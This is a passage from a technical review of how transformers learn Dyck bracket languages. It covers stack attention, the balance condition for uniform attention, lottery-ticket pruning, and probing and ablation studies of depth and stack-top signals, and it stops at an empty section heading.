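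Hahn's result is weaker for practical transformers, which use softmax attention and can take in every symbol at once. As the previous section described, changing one symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. With two bracket types, changing the type of one distant opening bracket can change which closing bracket is legal, but in a long string the network's probabilities for the two closing brackets barely change. The network therefore cannot assign high probability to the legal bracket in both cases, and its average loss stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount.

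This result limits the network's confidence, not its accuracy. A network that gives the correct bracket a probability of 50.1% has a poor loss but still ranks that bracket first. Hahn noted that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Layer normalization can get around the confidence limit by magnifying small differences by a factor that grows with n. Yao and colleagues use this to extend the lookup network to unlimited depth.

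### Adding an explicit stack

Another response is to build a stack into the architecture. Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, added a module to each layer, after the usual attention and feed-forward steps. For each position, the module computes a set of weights over the string that indicates where the stack top is. It also learns to assign probabilities to three operations:

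- Push puts all the weight on the current position.
- No-op copies the weights from the previous position.
- Pop finds the current stack top and restores the weights from just before it was pushed.

The new weights are an average of the three results, weighted by the operations' probabilities. This keeps every step differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust it.

If the module pushed at each opening bracket and popped at each closing one, it would handle `[ ( ) { ( )` as follows.

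| Position | Bracket | Operation | Weight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | push | position 1 |
| 2 | `(` | push | position 2 |
| 3 | `)` | pop | position 1 |
| 4 | `{` | push | position 4 |
| 5 | `(` | push | position 5 |
| 6 | `)` | pop | position 4 |

At position 6, the top of the stack is the `(` from position 5. The pop restores the weights from position 4, which point to the `{`, so the model doesn't need to calculate depth. But the weights at each position depend on those at the previous one, so the model has to compute them in order and loses much of the speed that makes transformers practical.

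Li and colleagues tested the module on four tasks that a machine with a stack can solve: reversing a string, carrying out a list of stack operations, evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 5, and solving equations modulo 5. They did not test it on a Dyck language. They trained five-layer transformers with 64 numbers per vector on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 100. The table gives accuracy in percent for models that fill in all the missing output symbols at once.

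| Task | Plain transformer | Transformer with stack attention | Recurrent network with a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 54.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stack operations | 50.4 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 30.1 | 34.3 | 91.0 |
| Solving equations | 20.0 | 29.8 | 89.9 |

These models had no position encodings. The best of the four encodings Li and colleagues tried raised the plain transformer to 79.4% on reversal and 70.9% on stack operations, still well below the model with a stack. In models that produced the output one symbol at a time, the stack again helped greatly on these two tasks but made essentially no difference on the two arithmetic tasks.

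The arithmetic tasks contain nested brackets but also require calculation modulo 5. Li and colleagues suspect that the calculation is the obstacle for the transformer, since the recurrent network with a stack did well on both tasks. Even a recurrent network without a stack scored 75.8% on modular arithmetic and 56.7% on equations. A stack gives a transformer access to the right earlier symbol, but the model still has to compute the answer from what it retrieves.

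On English text, the stack improved most models trained from scratch on small datasets but made pretrained models worse in every test. For example, GPT-2's perplexity on the WikiText-2 dataset was 29.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 55.0 with the stack added.

### The first evidence from trained models

*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) provided the first evidence that trained transformers attend to the stack top, several months before Yao and colleagues published the lookup network. Its transformers had considerable success on languages with more than one bracket type once they were given a start token, although Li and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that ordinary transformers cannot learn such languages.

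Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, four heads per layer and 256 numbers per vector, about 1.6 million parameters in total. The languages had one to four bracket types and no depth limit, and each model trained on 32,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. As in the Shuffle-k experiments, a string counted as correct only if the model gave the full set of legal next brackets at every position. The table gives the percentage of correct strings in two length ranges, both well beyond the training lengths. The LSTMs had about the same number of parameters. Their scores are for versions without a start token, because adding one slightly lowered their accuracy on languages with two or more bracket types.

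| Bracket types | Length | Transformer, no start token | Transformer, start token | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76–100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 102–126 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 76–100 | 14.5 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 102–126 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 76–100 | 32.6 | 93.2 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 102–126 | 5.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 76–100 | 42.9 | 93.8 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 102–126 | 9.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 |

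The start token hardly mattered with one bracket type, where counting is enough. With two types, it raised accuracy from 14.5% to 93.3% on the shorter test strings. It also helped with deep nesting in the two-type language, raising accuracy from about 38% to about 94% at a depth of 10. Accuracy with the token was about 72% at a depth of 20, while accuracy without it fell to zero beyond that depth.

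Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the benefit by examining attention in the second layer. In their examples from models with a start token, this attention was nearly hard. An opening bracket attended to itself, since it had just become the stack top. A closing bracket attended to the last bracket still open or, if none was left, to the start token, which thus marked the empty stack.

To measure this over many strings, they ran a real stack alongside the model. They called the attention compatible with the stack if, at every closing bracket that left at least one bracket open, at least one head gave its highest weight to the top of the stack. The models with a start token were fully compatible at training lengths and mostly compatible on longer strings. Between lengths 50 and 100, compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more.

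Yao and colleagues later proposed their lookup network as an explanation for this pattern. They suggested that the pattern weakens with depth because the conversion from the average to an angle is hard to learn for unlimited depths. The second layer's attention matches their design, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not check whether the first layer computes depth, which is the other half of the mechanism. They also did not test whether the predictions depended on the attention to the stack top, which later studies did by removing it.

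The two-type model without a start token was an exception in their own results. It was almost perfectly accurate on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, within the training range, but its attention was almost never compatible with a stack. It closed brackets some other way at those lengths, and later work produced many other accurate models without stack-like attention.

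## Solving brackets without stack-like attention

A transformer can close brackets correctly even if its attention never concentrates on the top of the stack. Wen and colleagues proved this for a family of two-layer networks, then trained small models whose attention varied widely across random seeds. Researchers often infer an algorithm from a single attention map or weight matrix. Wen and colleagues call such methods myopic and use Dyck languages to show how the inference can fail.

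### A first layer that outputs only type and depth

Their main theorem assumes a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket there and the nesting depth after reading it. Two brackets of the same type at the same depth therefore get the same output vector, wherever they are in the string.

The assumption comes from the lookup network, which uses positions to choose the latest of several brackets at the same depth. A minimal first layer discards those positions. In `[ { } { ( )`, the opening curly brackets at positions 2 and 4 have the same vector, so a head in the second layer must give them equal weight, although only the later one is still open. On strings like this, the networks in the theorem cannot put nearly all their attention on the stack top, so they must compute the answer another way. The theorem leaves open whether a network that has access to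 the positions would tend to look the bracket up.

The second layer has one attention head. Layer normalization rescales the head's output. The model then adds the current position's vector and passes the sum to a large feed-forward network, which predicts the next token.

### The balance condition

Suppose the model has just read a closing bracket, and call its vector q. The head compares q with every bracket so far. If s(x, q) is the attention score of bracket x and v(x) is its value vector, the head's output is

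(exp(s(x₁, q)) v(x₁) + … + exp(s(xₜ, q)) v(xₜ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of all the exponentials. Layer normalization discards the length of this vector, so dividing by Z makes no difference, and only the sum in the numerator matters.

An opening bracket at depth d and its closing partner, at depth d − 1, together add this to the sum:

u = exp(s(open, q)) v(open) + exp(s(close, q)) v(close)

The balance condition is that u must be zero for every type of bracket, every depth and every closing bracket q. In words, a pair that has already closed must leave no trace in later predictions. (Strictly, u may also be a vector whose entries are all equal, because layer normalization subtracts the mean.)

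This restricts the attention scores. For the pair to cancel, the two values must point in opposite directions, and their sizes must make up for any difference in attention. If the opener gets three times as much attention as its partner, the partner's value must be three times as large. The values are the same whatever q is, so the ratio between the two attention weights must be the same too. The difference s(open, q) − s(close, q) therefore cannot depend on q. Wen and colleagues write this as an equation for the query and key matrices:

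(e(open, d) − e(close, d − 1))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(q₁) − e(q₂)) = 0

Here e is a bracket's vector after the first layer, and q₁ and q₂ are any two closing brackets, which may differ in type and depth. The product on the left measures how much the score difference within a matched pair changes from q₁ to q₂.

The condition does not apply when the current token is an opening bracket, because that bracket is itself the top of the stack and its vector reaches the feed-forward network without passing through attention.

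Wen and colleagues describe the equation as "a very weak constraint on the attention patterns". Dyck(2, 4), for example, has eight kinds of matched pair, one for each combination of type and depth. The equation fixes how attention is split within each pair, but for any given q, the model can still weight the eight pairs relative to one another in any proportion, provided its vectors are wide enough. One network might attend mostly to the outermost brackets and another mostly to brackets that closed long ago. An earlier workshop version, *(Un)interpretability of Transformers*, describes the attention of a single layer as "nearly randomized" in some of these solutions.

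### Why any leftover is fatal

To prove that the condition is necessary, Wen and colleagues insert more and more matched pairs into a string. In the string `[ ( ) { ( )`, the stack top is `{`, so the next closing bracket must be `}`. If `[` replaces the `{`, the next closing bracket must be `]`.

Suppose we insert n extra copies of `( )` after position 1 in both strings. Each inserted pair closes immediately, so the stack and the correct answer do not change. The last bracket keeps the same type and depth, and a minimal first layer gives it the same vector. Only the attention sum changes, gaining n copies of u.

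If u is not zero, these copies eventually outweigh everything else. Suppose the stack top is encoded as (1, 0) for `{` and (0, 1) for `[`, and each inserted pair adds (0.1, 0.1). The feed-forward network receives only the direction of the sum, and the directions for `{` and `[` converge as more pairs are inserted.

| Inserted pairs | Sum when `{` is on top | Sum when `[` is on top | Angle between them |
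|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 10 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 36.9° |
| 100 | (11, 10) | (10, 11) | 5.5° |
| 1,000 | (101, 100) | (100, 101) | 0.6° |

As n grows, the feed-forward network receives almost the same input in both cases. Its output changes continuously with its input, so its two predictions also converge, and they cannot both be right. A network that reaches the best possible loss at every length therefore has u = 0. The inserted pairs can be of any type and at any depth, so u = 0 for all of them.

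The argument resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for proving that a language is not regular. According to the lemma, any long enough string in a regular language contains a substring that can be repeated any number of times, and the result will still be in the language. In this argument, the repeated substring is a matched pair of brackets.

Wen and colleagues prove the theorem for squared loss, but language models usually train with cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, a perfect model would give illegal brackets a probability of exactly zero. A softmax with finite weights can only approach zero, so no such network reaches the optimum the theorem describes. The insertion argument still explains why a leftover would hurt predictions on long strings.

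### Uniform attention and the summed stack

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because, when every score is zero, the difference between any two scores is zero for every query. In these networks the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, so any query and key matrices that meet it can solve the task with suitable values and a suitable feed-forward network.

The attention output has one slot for each depth up to D, and each slot has a separate coordinate for each bracket type. The value for an opening bracket at depth d adds 1 to the coordinate for its type in slot d, and the value for its closing partner subtracts 1 from the same coordinate. This doesn't require finding the opener, because the closing bracket's own type and depth determine the coordinate. Here are the contents of the slots as the sum runs over `[ ( ) { ( )`:

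| Position | Bracket | Depth | Change | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | 1 | add `[` to slot 1 | `[` | empty | empty |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | add `(` to slot 2 | `[` | `(` | empty |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | cancel `(` in slot 2 | `[` | empty | empty |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | add `{` to slot 2 | `[` | `{` | empty |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | add `(` to slot 3 | `[` | `{` | `(` |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | cancel `(` in slot 3 | `[` | `{` | empty |

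At position 6, the head gives each bracket a weight of 1/6. Both round pairs cancel out, so the output has 1/6 at `[` in slot 1, 1/6 at `{` in slot 2 and zeros everywhere else. Layer normalization rescales the two remaining entries to a standard size. The feed-forward network gets the depth, 2, from the current position's vector, so it reads slot 2, finds `{` and predicts `}` as the closing bracket.

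The feed-forward network can read only one slot by subtracting a large number from the entries of every slot whose depth does not match. The ReLU then sets those entries to zero and leaves the matching slot unchanged.

The attention output therefore contains the entire stack, but the attention map doesn't show it. Every position here has a weight of 1/6, as it would for any other string of six brackets. All the information about the brackets is in the values and how they add up, so a researcher who saw only the map might conclude that the head does nothing useful.

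Other balanced attention patterns work the same way. If the head weighted the `{` and the `[` differently, their entries in the sum would differ in size, but neither would be zero because softmax weights are always positive.

Wen and colleagues construct a two-layer network with uniform attention in both layers. It has a causal mask and a start token but no position encodings. Its first layer computes depth as a running average. The first layer of Hayakawa and Sato's later network does the same, but that network then looks up the stack top and does not need a slot for every depth.

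Keeping the whole stack takes more room than looking up one bracket. The construction uses a six-layer feed-forward network, while a standard transformer's has two layers. Ignoring constant factors, the network's width is k²D², which is 64 for Dyck(2, 4) and 40,000 for Dyck(20, 10). The feed-forward layers that Sharma and colleagues trained on Dyck(20, 10) were at most 256 numbers wide. The construction gives only an upper limit on the width needed, and a more compact code for the slots might need far less. Still, the proof does not show that a standard transformer has room for this solution in larger languages.

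The theorem also depends on normalizing the attention output alone. The standard GPT design instead adds this output to the residual stream before the next normalization. An average over t brackets contributes entries of about 1/t, so its share of the sum shrinks as the string grows, and normalizing the sum does not restore that share. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the balance condition is not sufficient in the standard design.

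### How much imbalance short strings allow

Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem for strings of limited length, since models train on such strings. If a network's loss is low enough, the leftover from each matched pair must be small compared with the information about the brackets still open.

The longer the string, the less leftover signal the model can tolerate from each matched pair. A string of N brackets contains at most N/2 pairs, so the leftover per pair can be no more than roughly 1/N of the useful signal. Suppose each pair leaves 1% of the signal from an open bracket, always in the same direction. In a string of 26 brackets, the leftovers add up to at most 13% of the signal, and the model may still answer correctly. In a string of 450 brackets, they can reach 225%. A model may therefore fail on long strings because of an error that hardly affects its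 training loss.

The requirement of a low enough loss is demanding because the proof relies on strings that repeat one pair many times, which are very rare in random data. When opening and closing are equally likely and there are two bracket types, a particular pair such as `( )` has a probability of 1/8 at each step, so the probability of ten in a row is about one in a billion. A model could fail on all such strings without visibly affecting its average loss. Ordinary strings also contain many matched pairs, but these vary in type and depth, and their leftovers may partly cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model with 97% accuracy is close to balanced.

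### Different models with the same weight matrix

The second theorem concerns pruning weight matrices, which means setting some of their weights to zero. Wen and colleagues prove that if a transformer with random weights is larger than a target network by a polynomial factor, then with high probability pruning alone, without any training, can make it approximate the target as closely as desired.

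The proof extends work on the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that large random networks already contain accurate smaller ones. For example, suppose the target is a single weight that multiplies its input by 0.5. In the random network, the input can reach the output by four routes, and each route multiplies it by two random weights. If the four products are 0.80, 0.22, −0.31 and −0.60, keeping the first and third routes gives 0.49. If the target were −0.1, keeping the first, third and fourth would give −0.11. With more routes, the best choice gets much closer to the target, and the number of routes needed grows only as the logarithm of the required accuracy.

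Each route passes through one weight from each matrix, and setting either weight to zero closes the route. One can therefore select routes using only the second matrix and leave the first unchanged. The first matrix is then the same whether the target is 0.5 or −0.1, so inspecting it doesn't reveal which one the network computes.

Wen and colleagues conclude that two transformers that compute different functions can both be pruned from the same large random network and still be identical in any single weight matrix one chooses. For example, one could solve the bracket task and the other compute an unrelated function, with the same key matrix in both.

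Their proof uses four random layers to imitate each layer of the target. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, showed that attention needs no extra layers. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so the 2025 proof treats this product as a single target matrix and approximates it by pruning two random ones. It does the same with the value and output matrices. The key and value vectors need to be wider than the input by only a logarithmic factor, and the error does not grow with the length of the string. However, the extension to whole transformers leaves out normalization layers, which the summed stack needs to work at every length.

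Both theorems establish that suitable prunings exist, but neither implies that ordinary training produces models that share a matrix in this way. Otsuka and colleagues also searched for such prunings in GPT-2 models with random weights, using a known algorithm that learns which weights to keep without changing their values. On WikiText-103, the pruned models' loss approached that of trained models when the random query and key weights had the scale the theory recommends. Random weights can therefore support a useful language model, though few researchers study models made this way.

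The theorem also applies only to individual matrices. The product of the query and key matrices determines every attention score, so analyzing this product avoids part of the problem. Two models that share a key matrix but have different query matrices will usually have different products.

### Attention across 40 seeds

To see whether ordinary training leads to diverse solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 tokens. All the models they compared were at least 97% accurate. Random guessing between the two closing brackets would give 50%.

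The second layer had only one attention head, so a stack-like pattern in that layer could not have been missed in another head. To compare two models, Wen and colleagues summed the squared differences between corresponding attention weights on the same string. They averaged this attention variation over 40 seeds for each design.

| Models compared | Attention variation |
|---|---|
| Trained, with position encodings | 2.20 |
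| Trained, without position encodings | 2.27 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained, with a fixed first layer | 0.24 |

The first two figures are 77% and 80% of the value for random patterns, whereas the variation would be close to zero if all the models had learned the same algorithm with the same attention. Attention is therefore a poor guide to what separately trained models have in common, even when they have the same task, architecture and accuracy.

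The measure compares models with each other, not with stack-like attention, so it does not indicate how many of the 40 models were stack-like. It also depends on how concentrated the attention is. Two heads that put all their weight on different positions differ by 2 at that step, while two heads that spread their weight widely differ by very little. A total of 2.20 could therefore come from one large difference or from small differences throughout the string. However, the attention maps that Wen and colleagues display include accurate models that clearly do not attend to the stack top.

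The last row of the table is for models in which Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, as the theorem assumes, and trained the rest. The variation fell to 0.24, less than a tenth of the random value. In theory, many attention patterns work with such a first layer, but training repeatedly produced similar ones. Much of the diversity among the ordinary models may therefore come from differences in their first layers, which the theorem does not cover.

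Even with the first layer frozen, though, Wen and colleagues report accurate models whose attention was diverse and did not follow the stack. The low figure means that models trained from different seeds had similar attention patterns, but those patterns could be unrelated to the stack top.

Later studies found much sharper attention. In most of the models Sharma and colleagues trained, for example, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the stack top. Diverse attention is thus one possible outcome of training on Dyck languages, and how often it occurs depends on the language and the training setup.

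### Penalizing imbalance

Wen and colleagues also used the balance condition to improve the models. They added a term to the training loss that penalizes a model when its output changes after balanced brackets are added to a string. Such brackets never affect the right answer, so a perfectly balanced model would incur no penalty.

They then tested the models on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, more than 14 times the longest training length. Models trained the standard way violated the balance condition considerably, and those with larger violations did worse on the long strings. Adding the penalty reduced the violations and substantially improved accuracy on these strings. Both results fit the approximate theorem, in which small leftovers add up until they hide the stack.

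Another set of experiments weakens this explanation. When Wen and colleagues trained models on Dyck prefixes, which may end with some brackets still open, the amount of imbalance no longer predicted how well a model handled long strings, but the penalty still helped. Adding balanced brackets makes a string longer, so the penalty may work partly by exposing the model to lengths and positions missing from the ordinary training data. Training a second group of models on the same longer strings without penalizing imbalance could separate the two effects.

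### What a less myopic method would find

The title *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* refers only to methods that examine individual attention patterns or single weight components, as Wen and colleagues define "myopic" in their presentation of the work. They state that mechanistic interpretability remains possible and that their results do not contradict circuit-level research, which traces how several components together produce an output.

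The uniform-attention network, for example, has an uninformative attention map, but its algorithm is simple, and one could discover it from the attention output. A linear probe trained on that output could recover the type of every open bracket, slot by slot. The probe would have to cover more than the top of the stack, because the contents of the lower slots distinguish a summed stack from a lookup.

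Ablation could also distinguish the two mechanisms. In `[ ( ) { ( )`, cutting the attention link from position 6 back to the `)` at position 3 should not affect a lookup network, which puts almost no weight on that link. In the summing network, the `)` cancels the earlier `(` in slot 2. Without it, slot 2 contains both `(` and `{`, and the network can no longer determine whether `)` or `}` should come next. Cutting the link to the `{` at position 4 would damage both networks, so an experiment that removed only the link to the top of the stack could not distinguish them.

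Wen and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, trusting an attention pattern because it looks like a sensible algorithm. A head may attend to the top of the stack while its values carry no information about the bracket's type, or while later layers ignore what it copies. Any mechanism inferred from stack-like or uniform attention is therefore a hypothesis until researchers intervene on the model and measure how its predictions change.

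## Which encoded signals the model uses

Probes can mislead in much the same way as attention maps, because a probe may recover nesting depth from a model's vectors even if the model would predict just as well without it. Two 2026 studies removed depth information from trained models and got seemingly contradictory results. The removal changed almost nothing in models of Dyck(20, 10) and harder bracket languages, but it made models of counting languages get nearly every string wrong.

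### How a readable signal can go unused

Consider a model whose final vector has two entries, one for the depth and one for the type of the bracket on top of the stack (+1 for round, −1 for square). Its output matrix uses only the second entry to choose a closing bracket. A probe can recover the depth exactly from the first entry, but changing that entry would not change the choice. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) presents a small network of this kind, in which a probe perfectly recovers the sum of two inputs from a unit that has no effect on the output.

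The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that unused information may be "leftover" from earlier processing. In a bracket model, for example, depth might remain in the vectors after an attention head has used it to find the stack top. Depth is also unusually easy to read. Jiang (2026) observes in *Refit the Probe* that a linear probe can recover it from any vector that contains the counts of opening and closing brackets. A head that spreads its attention evenly produces these counts, divided by the position, whether or not later layers use them.

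*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the language model BERT used linguistic properties, such as part of speech, by removing them from its vectors. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT's word predictions depended on it.

Removing the signal can fail, however. Suppose a model stores a quantity y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. Accuracy doesn't change if the rest of the model uses the second entry, even though the model depends on y. If the rest of the model uses the first entry, accuracy collapses while y is still available.

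Jiang studied four-layer transformers trained to output the nesting depth of Dyck(2, 10) strings. Removing a depth probe's main direction from the first layer's output reduced the models' accuracy by about a third, but a new probe trained on the edited vectors still recovered the depth perfectly. A new probe also recovered the depth after Jiang removed all ten directions that the original probe used. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the removed direction, but neither a drop nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the encoded quantity.

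A stricter test, which Elazar and colleagues also used, removes a direction, trains a new probe on what is left, removes that probe's direction and repeats. Jiang compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In the first layer of the Dyck models, removing 32 of the 128 directions this way eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. The procedure never erased depth completely. Even after 100 removals, a new probe identified the depth 31% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

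### Cutting the link to the stack top

In the Dyck study, Sharma and colleagues went beyond Dyck(20, 10) and trained two-layer, one-head transformers on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and depth limits of up to 18. When closing a bracket, the second-layer head in these models put nearly all its attention on the stack top, compared with the less than 2% that uniform attention would have put there.

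The researchers then masked the link to the stack top, which forces the head to divide its attention among the other positions. Across the four harder languages, this cut long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014. The table gives accuracy in percent for each language. The figures after masking are the original accuracies minus the reported drops.

| Language | Attention on stack top | Accuracy before | Accuracy after masking | Random guessing |
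|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck(20, 18) | 98.6 | 99.99 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Dyck(30, 14) | 98.3 | 99.81 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Dyck(40, 10) | 99.0 | 99.93 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Dyck(40, 18) | 98.3 | 99.86 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Without the link, the models did no better than picking a closing bracket at random. They had no backup mechanism that could overcome the wrong brackets now reaching them through the same attention head.

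The random links are a weak control because nearly all of them carried almost no attention, so removing one could hardly change the head's output. A link with about the same weight as the tested one would be a fairer control, but a head that puts 98% of its attention on one position has no other link that strong. The comparison still shows that masking alone is harmless.

Sharma and colleagues found further evidence with activation patching. They changed the type of an opening bracket and kept the cases where the model then predicted a closing bracket that would be wrong for the original string. They copied vectors from the original run into the run on the changed string. At the position where the model predicts the closing bracket, copying the vector from before the second layer's attention had no effect, but copying the one from after it fully restored the original prediction.

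The complete recovery is, in the paper's words, "an architectural identity". After the last attention step, no information moves between positions, so everything that follows depends only on the restored vector. Any model with this architecture would show full recovery at that point. The zero recovery before it is the informative result, because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached this position. Together with the masking experiment, this is strong evidence that the type arrives through the link to the stack top.

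### Removing depth and distance

Neither experiment shows how the head finds the stack top. The lookup network described earlier searches for it by depth, which suggests that depth may be essential. Sharma and colleagues tested this with probes for two quantities.

Their depth probe was a linear regression on the final layer's output vectors. In the main Dyck(20, 10) model, its predictions had a moderate correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and explained 44% of the variance. In the harder languages, the probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance. The distance probe was a linear map trained to make the gap between two positions' vectors equal the distance between their brackets in the parse tree. It did much worse, with a correlation of 0.35 and larger squared errors than always predicting the average distance would have given.

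Removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder languages. For distance, the researchers removed progressively larger sets of directions from the main model's 64-entry vectors. The table shows the average loss of long-distance accuracy.

| Directions removed | Directions from the distance probe | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
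| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Random directions matter more than the ones a probe selects, probably because the final vector has to encode which of 20 brackets comes next. Eight random directions overlap with every part of the vector, including the encoding of the next bracket, while the directions from the distance probe seem to avoid most of that encoding.

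Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models encode depth and distance but do not use them for prediction. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the models don't need these particular directions to choose the type of a closing bracket after the lookup.

The probes read vectors from the end of the network, and the paper's description implies that depth was removed there too. By then the second layer's attention had already found the stack top, so removing depth could not disrupt the search, even if the search depended on it. Jiang saw a similar effect in Pythia-410M, a pretrained model fine-tuned to output the depth of Dyck strings. Depth was easiest to read near the end of the network, where removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by about 4%. Removing it in a much earlier layer reduced accuracy by about 21% on average, although the figure varied widely between seeds.

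The same test also missed a signal that the model must use. Sharma and colleagues trained a probe that read the type of the stack top from the residual stream with 100% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction did much less damage than masking the attention link. They take this to mean that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But whatever attention retrieves can reach the output only through the residual stream, so the type has to be used there as well. The test could therefore miss the model's use of depth too.

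Removing one direction is probably not enough to erase the information that distinguishes 20 bracket types. A single direction can separate two types, and Jiang tested removing it from models trained to predict the stack top or the next closing bracket. At the most sensitive layer, this eliminated 72% to 95% of the accuracy above chance, depending on the task.

Long-distance accuracy also does not measure some uses of depth, because it ranks only closing brackets. For example, removing depth from the final vectors might make a Dyck(20, 10) model allow an eleventh open bracket without lowering this accuracy.

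One of Sharma and colleagues' own experiments further complicates their conclusion, because the probe's directions seem to matter a great deal in the search for the stack top, even though they hardly mattered in the final vectors. The experiment removed these directions from the second layer's queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. The share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed, by 0.82 with 16 and by 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from queries alone or keys alone was also harmful.

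However, the paper reports no random control for this experiment, and random removals of the same size did a lot of damage in the residual stream. The probe also learned its directions from the final vectors, but the model computes queries and keys from earlier ones, where the same directions may encode something else. The result is therefore consistent with a search guided by depth or distance, but does not show that the model performs one.

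### A seed with a different solution

Most of the additional seeds that Sharma and colleagues trained gave the same results, but one reached similar long-distance accuracy with its specialized attention in the first layer instead of the second. Someone who tested only the second layer of this model could easily have missed the important link.

It can't have performed the same lookup one layer earlier. In the first layer, an attention score depends only on the two tokens and their positions, since no earlier layer has computed the depth. Compare these strings:

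- `[ { { } } ( )`, where the stack top is the `[` at position 1
- `[ ( { ( ) ( )`, where the stack top is the `{` at position 3

Both strings have `[` at position 1, `{` at position 3 and `)` at position 7. A first-layer head attending from position 7 must therefore give positions 1 and 3 the same scores in both strings. It is wrong about the second string if it scores position 1 higher, and about the first if it scores position 3 higher. The model must have combined this attention with something else, but Sharma and colleagues do not establish what.

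They also trained the same architecture on English sentences built from a template, in which the model had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. In three of four seeds, masking the second-layer link between subject and verb cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The model from the fourth seed also passed some of the information through the first layer and failed only when the researchers masked both links.

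### Depth in counting languages

The first evidence from counting languages came only from probes. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers on strings with a single bracket type and on Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6, where each bracket type balances separately. They treated the counter for each type as the depth of a stack and trained a separate probe for each stack on the layer's output vectors.

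Even linear probes predict the depths well. To check that they were not just memorizing the data, Tiwari and colleagues trained control probes on shuffled depth labels. The linear probes' selectivity, meaning their accuracy minus that of the controls, was about 49 percentage points with one bracket type, 69 for a stack in Shuffle-2 and 84 for one in Shuffle-4.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that depth is easier to read with more bracket types because each stack changes less often. Stacks may also stay shallower when several types share a string, leaving the probe fewer depths to tell apart. As a check, the researchers applied their probes to a transformer whose weights they had compiled from a known bracket-counting program, and the probes recovered the depth there too. They explicitly do not claim that the trained models use the depths.

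*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested that claim on models of almost the same design. The models had one layer with four heads, were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and had to output every legal next symbol. They got every validation string right on Shuffle-2 through Shuffle-8.

For each stack, Singh trained a linear depth probe with one row of weights per possible depth. Singular value decomposition then gave the single direction w along which these rows vary most strongly. The experiment removed it from each final vector h:

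h′ = h − α(w · h)w

At α = 0 the vector is unchanged, and at α = 1 it has no component along w. As α rose to 1, the share of strings with every prediction right fell almost to zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

The whole-string score overstates the damage to individual predictions. If a model predicts each position correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a 50-symbol string entirely right only 0.5% of the time. Per-position accuracy also fell in Singh's models, but less sharply.

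Singh passed the edited vectors only through the output layer, so the experiment tests how the model reads out its answer, not how it computes depth. In these languages, the edits are almost certain to have some effect on the readout. A closing bracket is legal when its type's depth is above zero, and the output layer allows the bracket when its linear score is high enough. An accurate model's final vector must therefore contain a direction that separates depth zero from all greater depths, and a depth probe trained on the same vectors will tend to find a similar direction.

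The result confirms that the probe's direction overlaps with the one the output layer uses, and that most other directions don't matter. It does not establish that the model uses the full depth, since the correct output depends only on whether the depth is zero. A direction that separates depth 3 from depth 4 but not 0 from 1 might be just as easy for a probe to read and have no effect on the predictions.

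Singh also argues that the sharp collapse suggests that the model has no other encodings that could compensate. That doesn't follow, because the output layer has fixed weights and cannot switch to another copy of the depth. Training a new probe on the edited vectors would show whether such a copy exists, and Jiang's results suggest that it often does.

### How both results could be right

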